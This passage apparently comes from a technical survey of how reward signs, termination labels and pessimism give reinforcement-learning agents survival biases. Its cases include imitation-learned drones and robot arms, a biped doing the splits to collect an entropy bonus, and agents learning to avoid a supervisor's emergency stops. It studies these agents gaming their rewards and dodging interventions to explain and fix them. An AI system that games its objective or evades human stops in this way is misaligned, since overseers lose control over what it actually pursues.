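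In a task that the expert finishes, the shortcut could make an agent turn back from the goal. Suppose an agent in the three-state task already behaves exactly like the expert. For the step to the goal, the expert's target is 200 and the agent's is −200, so Q is 0. For the step from s₁ to s₂, the expert's target is 200 and the agent's is −2 + 0.99 × 0, so Q is 99. From s₂, going back to s₁ is therefore worth

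−2 + 0.99 × 99 = 96

while finishing is worth 0. Without the shortcut, both of the expert's steps would have a Q of 0 and going back would be worth −2.

The pull weakens as the agent loops, because finishing becomes rarer in its own experience and the expert's target of 200 then counts for more. The same arithmetic puts the balance at about 33 visits to s₁ per episode, compared with the expert's one. A benchmark in which robots have to keep moving could not reveal this problem, because the pull would, if anything, help them stay up.

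### A drone that can crash or arrive

In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to fly a drone through a forest. The planner takes a depth image, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal, and outputs ten waypoints for the next second of flight. An episode ends in failure if the drone hits an obstacle and in success if it reaches the goal. The demonstrations came from a conventional planner that had a full map of each simulated environment.

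Kim and colleagues started from LS-IQ with absorbing rewards of 2 and −2. Training was unstable, and they report that the agent received high rewards at terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. In principle, only an ending in a demonstration should receive the high value. But a neural network gives similar estimates for similar inputs, and the view just before a successful arrival close to an obstacle may look much like the view just before a crash. A value of 200 for the arrival could then raise the estimate for the crash.

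They lowered the expert's absorbing reward from 2 to 0 and left the agent's at −2. They also calculated the absorbing state's value directly, whereas their version of LS-IQ had learned it through repeated updates. The original LS-IQ already calculates this value directly, so only the lower reward is new.

The table shows the average mission progress, a measure of how far the drone got towards a goal 60 m ahead, over 30 flights on each map.

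| Tree density | Behavioural cloning | LS-IQ, as Kim and colleagues ran it | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree per 80 m² | 48.4 | 58.3 | 91.3 |
| One tree per 50 m² | 43.4 | 45.9 | 85.1 |
| One tree per 30 m² | 37.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| One tree per 25 m² | 24.3 | 31.9 | 58.5 |

Kim and colleagues give these figures in metres, but they are probably percentages. At one tree per 30 m², RAPID's 79.4 is more than both the drone's average flight length of 55.7 m and the distance to the goal. As a percentage, it would be about 48 m of progress, which is plausible for a 55.7 m flight.

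Either way, the improvement is large, and it probably comes from the treatment of endings, since LS-IQ and RAPID otherwise had the same network and training settings. Kim and colleagues made both changes at once, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

The direct calculation worked in RAPID, although Kostrikov and colleagues found it less stable than repeated updates in DAC. RAPID's absorbing rewards are constants, whereas DAC's come from a discriminator whose output changes during training, and the formula magnifies those changes.

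Repeated updates are slow here. Like many algorithms, RAPID calculates its targets from a copy of the value network that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. Even if the current network always fitted its target perfectly, an absorbing value that starts at 0 would need about 14,000 updates to get halfway to −200. During that time, a crash would look much less serious than it is.

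The new rewards also favour longer flights. With rewards of 2 and −2, the goal is worth 0 to a drone that reaches it as often as the expert does, but with 0 and −2 it is worth −100. If the rewards for ordinary steps stay balanced around zero, a drone that imitates perfectly would do better by never reaching the goal. This may matter little in a forest, where crashes are the main danger, but Kim and colleagues have replaced a symmetric rule with the assumption that endings are mostly bad. Mission progress is a poor test of this side effect, because a drone that stopped just short of the goal would still score highly.

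Kim and colleagues sampled short path segments around obstacles as demonstrations, and they note that many of these are not complete episodes. The expert's arrivals may therefore be rarer in the data than they would be in full flights. As with DAC, the value of an ending then depends partly on how the researchers prepared the demonstrations.

### A reward from a cloned policy

Coherent soft imitation learning, which Watson, Huang and Heess proposed in 2023, begins with behavioural cloning and turns the result into a reward. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, describe the method and apply it to large robot policies. The reward compares the cloned policy π with a policy p that chooses uniformly at random:

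r = α(log π(a|s) − log p(a|s))

The number α scales the reward. Suppose α is 1 and there are four actions, so p is 0.25 for each. If the cloned policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.97 and each other action 0.01, the expert's action gets a reward of log(0.97/0.25) = 1.36 and each other action gets −3.22. The method needs the cloned policy to choose uniformly at random in states unlike any in the demonstrations, so that every action there gets a reward of 0. The agent then has a reason to follow the demonstrations and to return to them after a mistake.

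The formula comes from a standard result about agents that maximise reward but pay a cost for departing from p. The best policy for such an agent is

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Taking logarithms gives α log(π/p) = Q − V, and replacing Q by r + γV(s′) gives r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the value function as the potential. If the cloned policy is optimal for some true reward, it is also optimal for this shaped reward. Training can then start from the clone and improve it, whereas many methods quickly lose what the clone had learned.

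Shaping of this kind should not create a preference for long episodes if the potential is zero at the end. In the theory, the penalty for departing from p exactly cancels the new reward for the cloned policy, so each step nets zero. The actual algorithm instead penalizes departures from the cloned policy. The clone therefore incurs no penalty and keeps its whole reward, which is positive on average (1.22 per step in the example with four actions).

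A robot close to finishing could therefore increase its total reward by undoing some of its work. One wrong action lowers the total by 3.22, but three expert actions raise it by 4.07, so the robot gains from a mistake that forces it to repeat its last three steps. It can then make the same mistake again. Scherer and colleagues warn of this survival bias in tasks that end in success.

Subtracting the largest possible reward from every step fixes this, because it leaves no step with a positive reward. In the example, the expert's action then earns 0, a wrong action earns −4.57, and any action in an unfamiliar state earns −1.36. Repeating the last three steps can therefore no longer make up for the mistake.

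This requires the reward to have a maximum. With continuous actions, a very confident policy can have an arbitrarily high probability density at the expert's action, so the original method adds a small minimum variance to the policy's predictions, which limits the density and therefore the reward. Scherer and colleagues instead subtract the highest reward in the demonstrations and clip any rewards that are still positive. This reduces the shift to roughly what the data require. A larger shift would penalize good steps too and strengthen the incentive to end the episode.

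### Finishing the task with a large robot policy

Scherer and colleagues used the method to improve pi-0.5, a policy for controlling robots from camera images, made by the company Physical Intelligence. Training its billions of parameters by trial and error takes a lot of computation, so they left it unchanged and trained a small second policy. The robot carries out the average of the two policies' actions. When the simulator signals success, the episode moves to the absorbing state.

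For comparison, they trained other methods with a reward of −1 per step. One used the same small policy, demonstrations and kind of learning algorithm, so it comes close to a constant-reward baseline. The table gives median success rates on five simulated tasks. The fourth column shows the best of three other published methods on each.

| Task | pi-0.5 alone | −1 per step, same small policy | −1 per step, best other method | Shifted learned reward |
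|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 78% | 5% | 100% | 98% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 10% | 94% | 80% |
| Threading | 14% | 0% | 78% | 92% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 12% | 98% | 100% |

With the same small policy, the learned reward worked far better than the constant one, so its success cannot come from the negative sign alone. Training with the constant reward usually left the robot performing worse than pi-0.5 did before training, so the main problem was probably unstable learning rather than a wrong incentive. On Coffee and Mug Cleanup, another method did at least as well with −1 per step, so a learned reward was not necessary there, although all of these methods had pi-0.5 and its demonstrations to start from.

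Scherer and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to push a cube over a finish line without leaving a marked track. After about 28 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded almost every time. Pi-0.5 succeeded about 50% of the time after training on the same amount of additional demonstration data.

They report no run with the unshifted reward, so the experiments do not show how often the robot would have avoided finishing. The argument for the shift rests on the reward's incentives and earlier failures of positive rewards in tasks with a goal.

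The shift adds an assumption that the demonstrations did not supply, which is that ending the episode is good. This is true in these simulated tasks because the absorbing state follows success. If dropping the mug also ended the episode, a robot in an unfamiliar position would receive −1.36 per step in the four-action example, or −136 in total if it never found its way back. If it dropped the mug at once, it would receive −4.57 at worst. For a walking robot, the same shift would reward an early fall, so a designer who uses this method has to know whether an ending means success or failure before choosing the constant.

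## What does an agent do with no reward, or a wrong one?

Agents with no task reward often learn to avoid ending an episode, because another part of the learning algorithm gives the remaining steps a value. The zero reward alone should not make an agent care when or how an episode ends, since with c = 0 at every step, episodes of all lengths have a return of zero. Agents with plainly wrong rewards can also stay upright or reach their goals, for reasons that have little to do with those rewards.

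### A bonus for acting at random

Like soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, gives a bonus for random choices. At each step it adds α times the policy's entropy, where α is a weight and the entropy is the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions the policy might choose. With four actions the bonus can reach 1.39α per step, so an agent whose task reward is zero still has a survival bias.

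With continuous actions, such as motor voltages, entropy can be negative. An agent that chooses uniformly from a range of width w has an entropy of log w, which is 0.69 for a width of 2 but −1.61 for a width of 0.2. The entropy bonus can therefore favour long episodes early in training, when choices are nearly random, and short ones later, when the policy has narrowed. Rescaling a motor command from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1] also lowers the entropy by 2.3, which could reverse the bias even though the task is the same.

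*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) isolates the effect in a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode ends. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1. Numbers below 0.8 move it left and the rest move it right.

With α = 0.2, choosing at random earns a bonus of 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 per step, which turns the penalty of 0.05 into a net reward of 0.09. To move right on purpose, the agent has to choose from a range of width 0.2, which makes the bonus at most −0.32. An agent that always moves left can choose from a range of width 1.8, for a net reward of about 0.07 per step. The agent is meant to finish quickly, but it earns more total reward by staying at the left end.

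SAC with a fixed α made hardly any progress on this task. When it could adjust α during training, as is usual, it eventually succeeded every time but learned more slowly than two modified versions, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite still favours random choices when it updates the policy but leaves the bonus out of its value estimates. SACZero subtracts a running average from the bonus so that the bonus averages zero. Both learned the task well with otherwise identical settings. All three methods found the best policy in a version of the task where reaching the right end did not end the episode, so the awkward controls alone cannot explain SAC's failure.

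The bonus also affected a more natural task, in which a two-legged robot can earn 300 points by walking to a distant target and loses 100 if it falls. After about a million training steps, most SAC episodes reached the 1,600-step limit. In one failure that Yu and colleagues examined, the robot did the splits and stayed there, collecting the bonus. The algorithm had reduced the bonus to almost nothing by about 1.2 million training steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million, so a bias can outlast the reward that caused it. The penalty for falling may have encouraged the splits, but SACLite and SACZero had the same penalty and learned to walk much sooner.

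Subtracting the average doesn't remove every effect of the bonus, because some states still allow more randomness than others. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero did worse than SACLite.

### Zero reward and an emergency stop

A human supervisor can guide a robot by pressing an emergency stop whenever it does something unacceptable. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* uses these stops to improve a prior policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Its method gives the agent a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise, and subtracts a penalty at each step for departing from the prior policy. The penalty is a small weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the prior, which is zero when they match.

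As a check, the experimenters set the penalty for a stop to zero in Lunar Lander. The best possible return is then zero, which the agent gets by keeping to the prior policy. If each stop also counts as a termination, the time after it is worth zero too, so the agent should have no reason to change. Instead, it learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate at landing fell sharply.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* attributes this to the rewards that an agent can no longer collect once an episode ends. Under the exact objective, however, no rewards are positive, so the agent must have wrongly estimated that continuing was worth more than zero. One untested explanation is that the error comes from the practical algorithm, which replaces the prior policy's action probabilities with a narrow bell curve around the preferred action, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The log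 of that density peaks at about 2.1 per motor command. In theory, this positive term cancels against the agent's own entropy term. If the cancellation is inexact, every step close to the prior policy can bring a small reward, much like SAC's bonus.

In a related experiment on HalfCheetah, again with no penalty for stops, performance collapsed when the algorithm used the prior policy's original action densities but stayed close to the prior policy's level when it used the bell curve. A collapse alone therefore doesn't prove that endings caused it. The stronger evidence from Lunar Lander is that the agent was stopped less and less often, even though stops carried no penalty.

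The remedy is to treat a stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm adds the estimated value of the next state:

target = −e + γV(s′)

Here e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the robot and 0 otherwise. With the truncation label, a stop reduces the return by exactly the penalty the designer chose. Treating it as a termination would instead set the value of everything after the stop to zero, and the resulting reduction grows with the algorithm's estimate of what the remaining steps are worth.

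With this target and the penalty for stops restored, the agent landed successfully in 99% of test episodes, even when the simulated supervisor reacted 32 steps late. When random false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt about 90% of otherwise successful runs, the success rate was 91%. False alarms still penalized the agent and cut short its experience, but they did not make it abandon the task.

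The same experiments include a method called RLIF, which also penalises stops but has no prior policy to stay close to. Once an RLIF agent avoids all stops, its task reward is zero everywhere and only the entropy bonus distinguishes one safe behaviour from another. In one test, the supervisor intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. These stops ruled out some bad behaviour but gave no information about the goal of landing. RLIF's agents learned to avoid the ground altogether, while agents that also had a prior policy learned to land. RLIF's behaviour also varied between runs, as one would expect when the reward determines so little of it.

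### Curiosity and the value of dying

Curiosity gives an agent a reward without any task. One common form is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's own model gave to what happened next. With continuous observations, p is a density, so this reward can be positive or negative. Burda and colleagues instead used the squared prediction error, which is never negative. They divided the rewards by a running measure of their spread but did not subtract the average, so the rewards kept their sign. They also hid the ends of games from their agents to avoid a survival bias.

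Suppose that a curious player earns 0.5 per step in new territory and 0.05 per step near the start, and that returning to new territory after a death takes 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, continuing forever in new territory is worth 50. If the algorithm treats death as an ending worth zero, dying loses all 50. If death leads back to the start, the next game is worth 21.5 (3.2 from the familiar stretch and 18.3 from the new territory after it), so dying loses only 28.5. Once the player has learned to predict everything equally well and earns 0.05 everywhere, dying loses 5 if death is treated as an ending and nothing if it leads back to the start. In the latter case, a player could even gain by dying if the start had become the least predictable part of the game.

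In Breakout, curiosity happens to favour survival. Each brick that the ball removes leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing all lives restores the original wall, which the agent can predict well. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer during training, until they were so long that the game software malfunctioned and began to cycle through background colours. These agents prolonged their games even though they received no reward for survival and no signal when a game ended. Hiding the end of an episode from an agent therefore removes only one possible cause of long episodes.

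Curiosity is also a poor substitute for a task reward in some games. The agents did worse than random players in a few, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues also added a television to a maze, which the agent could switch to a random channel. The unpredictable picture kept generating reward and drastically slowed the agent's search for the goal.

### Staying within the recorded data

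An offline learner learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without trying any actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained such learners after replacing the true reward with zero on every step, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Many of the policies worked well, and some did better than policies trained on the true reward.

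If an offline algorithm overestimates the value of an action that isn't in its data, it can't try the action and correct the estimate. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions missing from the data and to states from which the data show no way forward.

Li and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with a key worth 1 and lava worth −1. The recorded runs are far from perfect. A run stops early if the agent touches the lava, and otherwise continues until the time limit. The key is an absorbing state, so an agent that reaches it can stay there forever. The learning algorithm starts from a pessimistic value for every state and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from each action's value, where n is the number of times that action appears in that state in the data. An action that appears 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of one that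 appears once.

With each of the three wrong rewards, the algorithm learned the same policy, which reached the key and avoided the lava. Behavioural cloning failed on the same data because it copies common actions even when the recordings that contain them end soon afterwards, whereas the pessimistic algorithm accounts for where an action leads.

A reward of zero can produce this preference. Suppose that every recorded step is worth 0 and that the learner values every step outside the data at −1, which totals −100 at γ = 0.99. A route whose recording breaks off after 10 steps is then worth −90.4, and one that breaks off after 100 steps is worth −36.6. A route to the key is worth 0, because the agent can stay at the key without leaving the data. Pessimism therefore has the same effect on these values as an absorbing state at the edge of the data that gives −1 per step forever.

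This "survival instinct", as Li and colleagues call it, differs from the bias of a positive constant reward because of where that state lies. A positive constant reward makes an agent avoid every termination, including the goal, whereas a pessimistic learner avoids states its data don't cover. If the data include the goal as an absorbing state, the learner can safely stay within the data forever by reaching the goal.

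### When does a wrong reward still lead to the right policy?

Li and colleagues prove that a learner can do nearly as well as the best policy on the true reward, and will rarely leave the recorded data, if three main conditions hold:

- The data cover every state and action that the best policy visits.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough about everything else.
- Among the policies that stay within the data, those that do best on the wrong reward are also nearly the best on the true one.

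The result depends mostly on the third condition, which Li and colleagues call a positive data bias. With a reward of zero, all policies that stay within the data are equally good, so the condition requires each of them to be nearly optimal under the true reward. This holds if an optimal policy produced all the data, since following that policy is then the only way to stay within the data. It can also hold for data from bad policies if longer recordings come closer to the best behaviour, which they call a length bias. This bias arises naturally in Hopper data because a fall ends the recording.

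They tested five algorithms on recordings from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah in D4RL, a standard collection of offline data. The table shows results for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms, on two sets of Hopper data. A partly trained policy produced the "medium" data and a random one produced the "random" data. D4RL scales its scores so that 0 is a random policy's score, about −20 points, and 100 is an expert's score, 3,234 points. Converting the scores back to points and dividing by the average episode length gives the points per step.

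| Policy | Medium data: score | Steps | Points per step | Random data: score | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that produced the data | 44.3 | 457 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 93 | 1.0 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 808 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 79 | 2.0 |
| ATAC, true reward, falls removed | 88.1 | 840 | 3.4 | 18.8 | 567 | 1.0 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 22.6 | 714 | 1.0 |
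| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 999 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 553 | 1.0 |
| ATAC, negated reward | 91.5 | 998 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 959 | 1.0 |

On the medium data, agents trained with the wrong rewards scored higher than the agent trained with the true one because they hardly ever fell. They did not hop faster, since they earned about 3.0 points per step, slightly less than the policy that produced the data. The agent with the true reward earned more per step but stayed up for only 808 steps on average.

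On the random data, the agents with wrong rewards earned about 1 point per step, which is Hopper's bonus for staying alive. They had probably learned to stand almost still. They scored roughly three to five times as much as the agent with the true reward, but the data contained no competent hopping for them to sustain.

Before training on a wrong reward, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every recording that ended in a fall. Otherwise, the terminal states would have added an absorbing state to the data, and an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. The agents with wrong rewards therefore trained on different data from the agent with the true reward. The row with falls removed gives the true-reward score after the same deletion. The score rose only from 84.8 to 88.1 on the medium data, but from 5.6 to 18.8 on the random data, so most of the apparent advantage of a zero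 reward on the random data comes from the deletion.

Tuning with the true reward also gave the learners some help. For each combination of data and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings per algorithm, mostly different degrees of pessimism, and kept the one that scored best on the true task. The final scores come from new training runs, but someone without the true reward could not choose settings this way.

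### Where the survival instinct fails

Survival alone determines less of an agent's behaviour when there are more ways to stay within the data. D4RL's "medium-replay" data contain the steps an agent took while still learning, so they cover many kinds of behaviour. On the Hopper version, a second pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, scored 101.4 with the true reward but only 32.4 with a zero reward and 31.0 with the negated one. All three agents stayed up for the full 1,000 steps. A score of 31 corresponds to 1 point per step, so the agent with the negated reward apparently survived by standing still. This variety in the data, which usually helps a learner, made a correct reward more important here.

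HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the recordings all have the same length. On a mixture of medium and expert data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones. Behavior cloning scored 67.9. When all the data came from an expert, the wrong rewards did little harm, and ATAC scored at least 92 with each.

Another algorithm, CQL, scored poorly on Walker2d with wrong rewards, but the rewards may not be the cause. On the medium data, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with a zero reward. It also scored only 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become less stable when the data contain no terminal states.

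Tasks with a goal are a stricter test, because an agent that only prolonged the episode would not finish the task. Li and colleagues used 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. For each task, they recorded 10 runs of a hand-written policy and 100 runs of the same policy with random disturbances. They tested the learned policies on goals that were not in the data. The table shows ATAC's success rates on five of the tasks.

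| Task | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg from the side | 58% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Reach a position | 59% | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Push an object | 19% | 48% | 48% | 27% |
| Open a drawer | 88% | 72% | 35% | 69% |
| Pick an object from a bin | 72% | 41% | 49% | 37% |

The true reward lies between −1 and 0, so the negated reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that learned by trial and error from the negated reward would collect more of it by avoiding the goal. ATAC still inserted the peg in 92% of tests.

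Its settings suggest how pessimism can outweigh such a reward. With γ = 0.998, ATAC's value estimates can go as low as −1,000. A failed run that collects the maximum of 1 per step for 500 steps has a discounted total of 316. If the learner values the unknown time after the recording at −1,000, that adds −367 after discounting, so the whole run is worth −51, while finishing is worth at least 0. If the learner valued the unknown time at only −500, the failed run would be worth 132 and the agent would avoid the goal.

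ATAC did worse than cloning on the last two tasks even with the true reward, so those failures are better evidence about the algorithm than about the effect of wrong rewards.

The good results also depend on how Li and colleagues labelled the endings. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and they note that such data have no positive bias in general. They made reaching the goal a terminal state, which marked the goal as a safe place to stay. For Hopper and Walker2d, they instead deleted the terminal states. The learner had the wrong reward in both cases, but the labels still indicated that goals were good and falls were not.

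### Testing algorithms on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues propose that researchers train every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as on the true one. The comparison would separate what an algorithm gains by maximising reward from what it gains by staying within convenient data. It serves the same purpose as training an imitation learner with an uninformative discriminator. They also turn the results into a measure of the data:

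estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest of the returns with the zero, random and negated rewards. The bias is defined as infinite if J_worst reaches J*. Using ATAC's scores and an expert score of 100 for J*, the bias is about 12 for the medium Hopper data and about 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah data. When the bias is high, a good score on those data is weak evidence of learning from the reward.

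The measured bias depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the medium Hopper data, CQL's worst score with a wrong reward was 36.9, which gives a bias of only 1.6. A low value can mean that the data contain little information about the task, or that the algorithm failed to use it. If terminal states are removed for only some of the runs, the runs differ in more than their reward, so a fair test also needs a run with the true reward on the same edited data.

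Designers can use the survival instinct deliberately. In a preliminary experiment on navigation tasks with safety penalties, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that incurred a penalty and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised safety methods on many tasks, but they incurred high penalties on tasks that required driving in circles. The survival instinct also makes unwanted patterns in data hard to correct, because changing the rewards may not change what the agent learns.

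### Failures that drop out of the calculation

A goal-reaching agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat failure as almost harmless. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains agents to reach many goals without any reward from a designer. The algorithm takes a recorded step and picks a later one, h steps ahead, with probability (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹, so nearer steps are more likely. The robot's position at that later step counts as a goal that the earlier action led to. A network called the critic learns to tell these goals from goals taken from other recordings. Its score indicates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal, and the policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

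In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found an error in how this method treats failures. If the robot falls, the recording has no later positions, so the algorithm picks only from moments before the fall and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. For a robot L steps from falling, the original probabilities add up to 1 − γᴸ, which the paper calls the survival mass. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.63 for 100. Rescaling therefore multiplies the robot's chances of being at its goal by about 10 when it is 10 steps from falling, but by only 1.6 when it is 100 steps away.

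The error can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose that one action makes the robot rush to a goal, where it arrives on the sixth step and falls after the twentieth. The discounted share of time at the goal is 0.99⁵ − 0.99²⁰ = 0.13. With another action, the robot arrives on the 51st step and stays forever, for a share of 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61, so the slower action is better. But after rescaling, the first action gets 0.13/0.18 = 0.73 while the second stays at 0.61, so the agent learns to rush and fall.

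Dividing by 1 − γᴸ gives the same result as repeating the L steps before the fall forever, since

1 + γᴸ + γ²ᴸ + … = 1/(1 − γᴸ)

The algorithm thus values a fall as if the robot could immediately repeat the same steps. The correct value after a fall here is zero, because a fallen robot spends no more time at its goal.

The correction has two parts. The first gives each recorded example a weight of 1 − γᴸ in the critic's training, so short runs before a fall no longer count too much. The second adds log Z(s,a) to the critic's score, where Z is the robot's expected survival mass after an action. A small separate network learns Z from recordings, using only whether a failure occurred before a randomly chosen future moment. In the example, the survival mass is 0.18 for rushing and 1 for the slower action. Multiplying by these numbers restores the original values of 0.13 and 0.61.

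Li, Duan and colleagues considered representing failure as an absorbing state, which would also account for the missing probability. They decided against it because so many recordings share that state that the critic would need to treat it specially, and because nobody would give a robot failure as a goal.

They compared the corrected method with the original on 12 simulated tasks, each limited to 1,000 steps. Some robots had to avoid obstacles or pits, and others only had to stay upright. The table shows averages over five training runs for four of the tasks.

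| Task | Steps at goal, original | Steps at goal, corrected | Steps survived, original | Steps survived, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot among moving obstacles | 1.9 | 2.0 | 555 | 632 |
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 277 | 684 | 422 | 911 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 | 266 | 146 | 386 |
| Humanoid, large course with pits | 8 | 474 | 112 | 647 |

The corrected method averaged higher on both measures in all 12 tasks, although the gains in time at the goal were small in three. The point robot's figures are low because its goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it.

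In an experiment with the humanoid on open ground, adding log Z produced most of the improvement. With smaller networks than in the main comparison, the agent trained with the original method spent 14 steps at the goal. Reweighting the examples alone raised this to 28, adding log Z alone raised it to 289, and using both raised it to 297. This supports the explanation that the agent's main problem was ignoring how much of its future it would lose by taking a risky action.

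Li, Duan and colleagues made the ground more slippery and weakened many of the humanoid's motors so that the robots would fall more often. Both methods faced the same conditions, but the correction would probably help less with robots that rarely fail.

On five of the 12 tasks, all with the four-legged robot, the corrected agents reached the goal in a smaller share of episodes than the original ones. On open ground, for example, the share fell from 87% to 81%. The robots that did arrive stayed much longer, so the correction makes sense on these tasks if the objective counts time at the goal, but not if a single arrival is enough.

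Unlike a survival bonus, the log Z term needs no tuned weight, because the definition of the value sets it to 1. When Li, Duan and colleagues increased the weight to 5, the robots generally survived longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied by task. The estimate of Z can be too high, because the method counts a run that reaches the time limit as having survived all later moments. The method also assumes that early endings are failures. Reaching a goal never ended an episode in these tasks. If it did, and the program labelled those endings as failures, the robot would learn to stay away from its goal.
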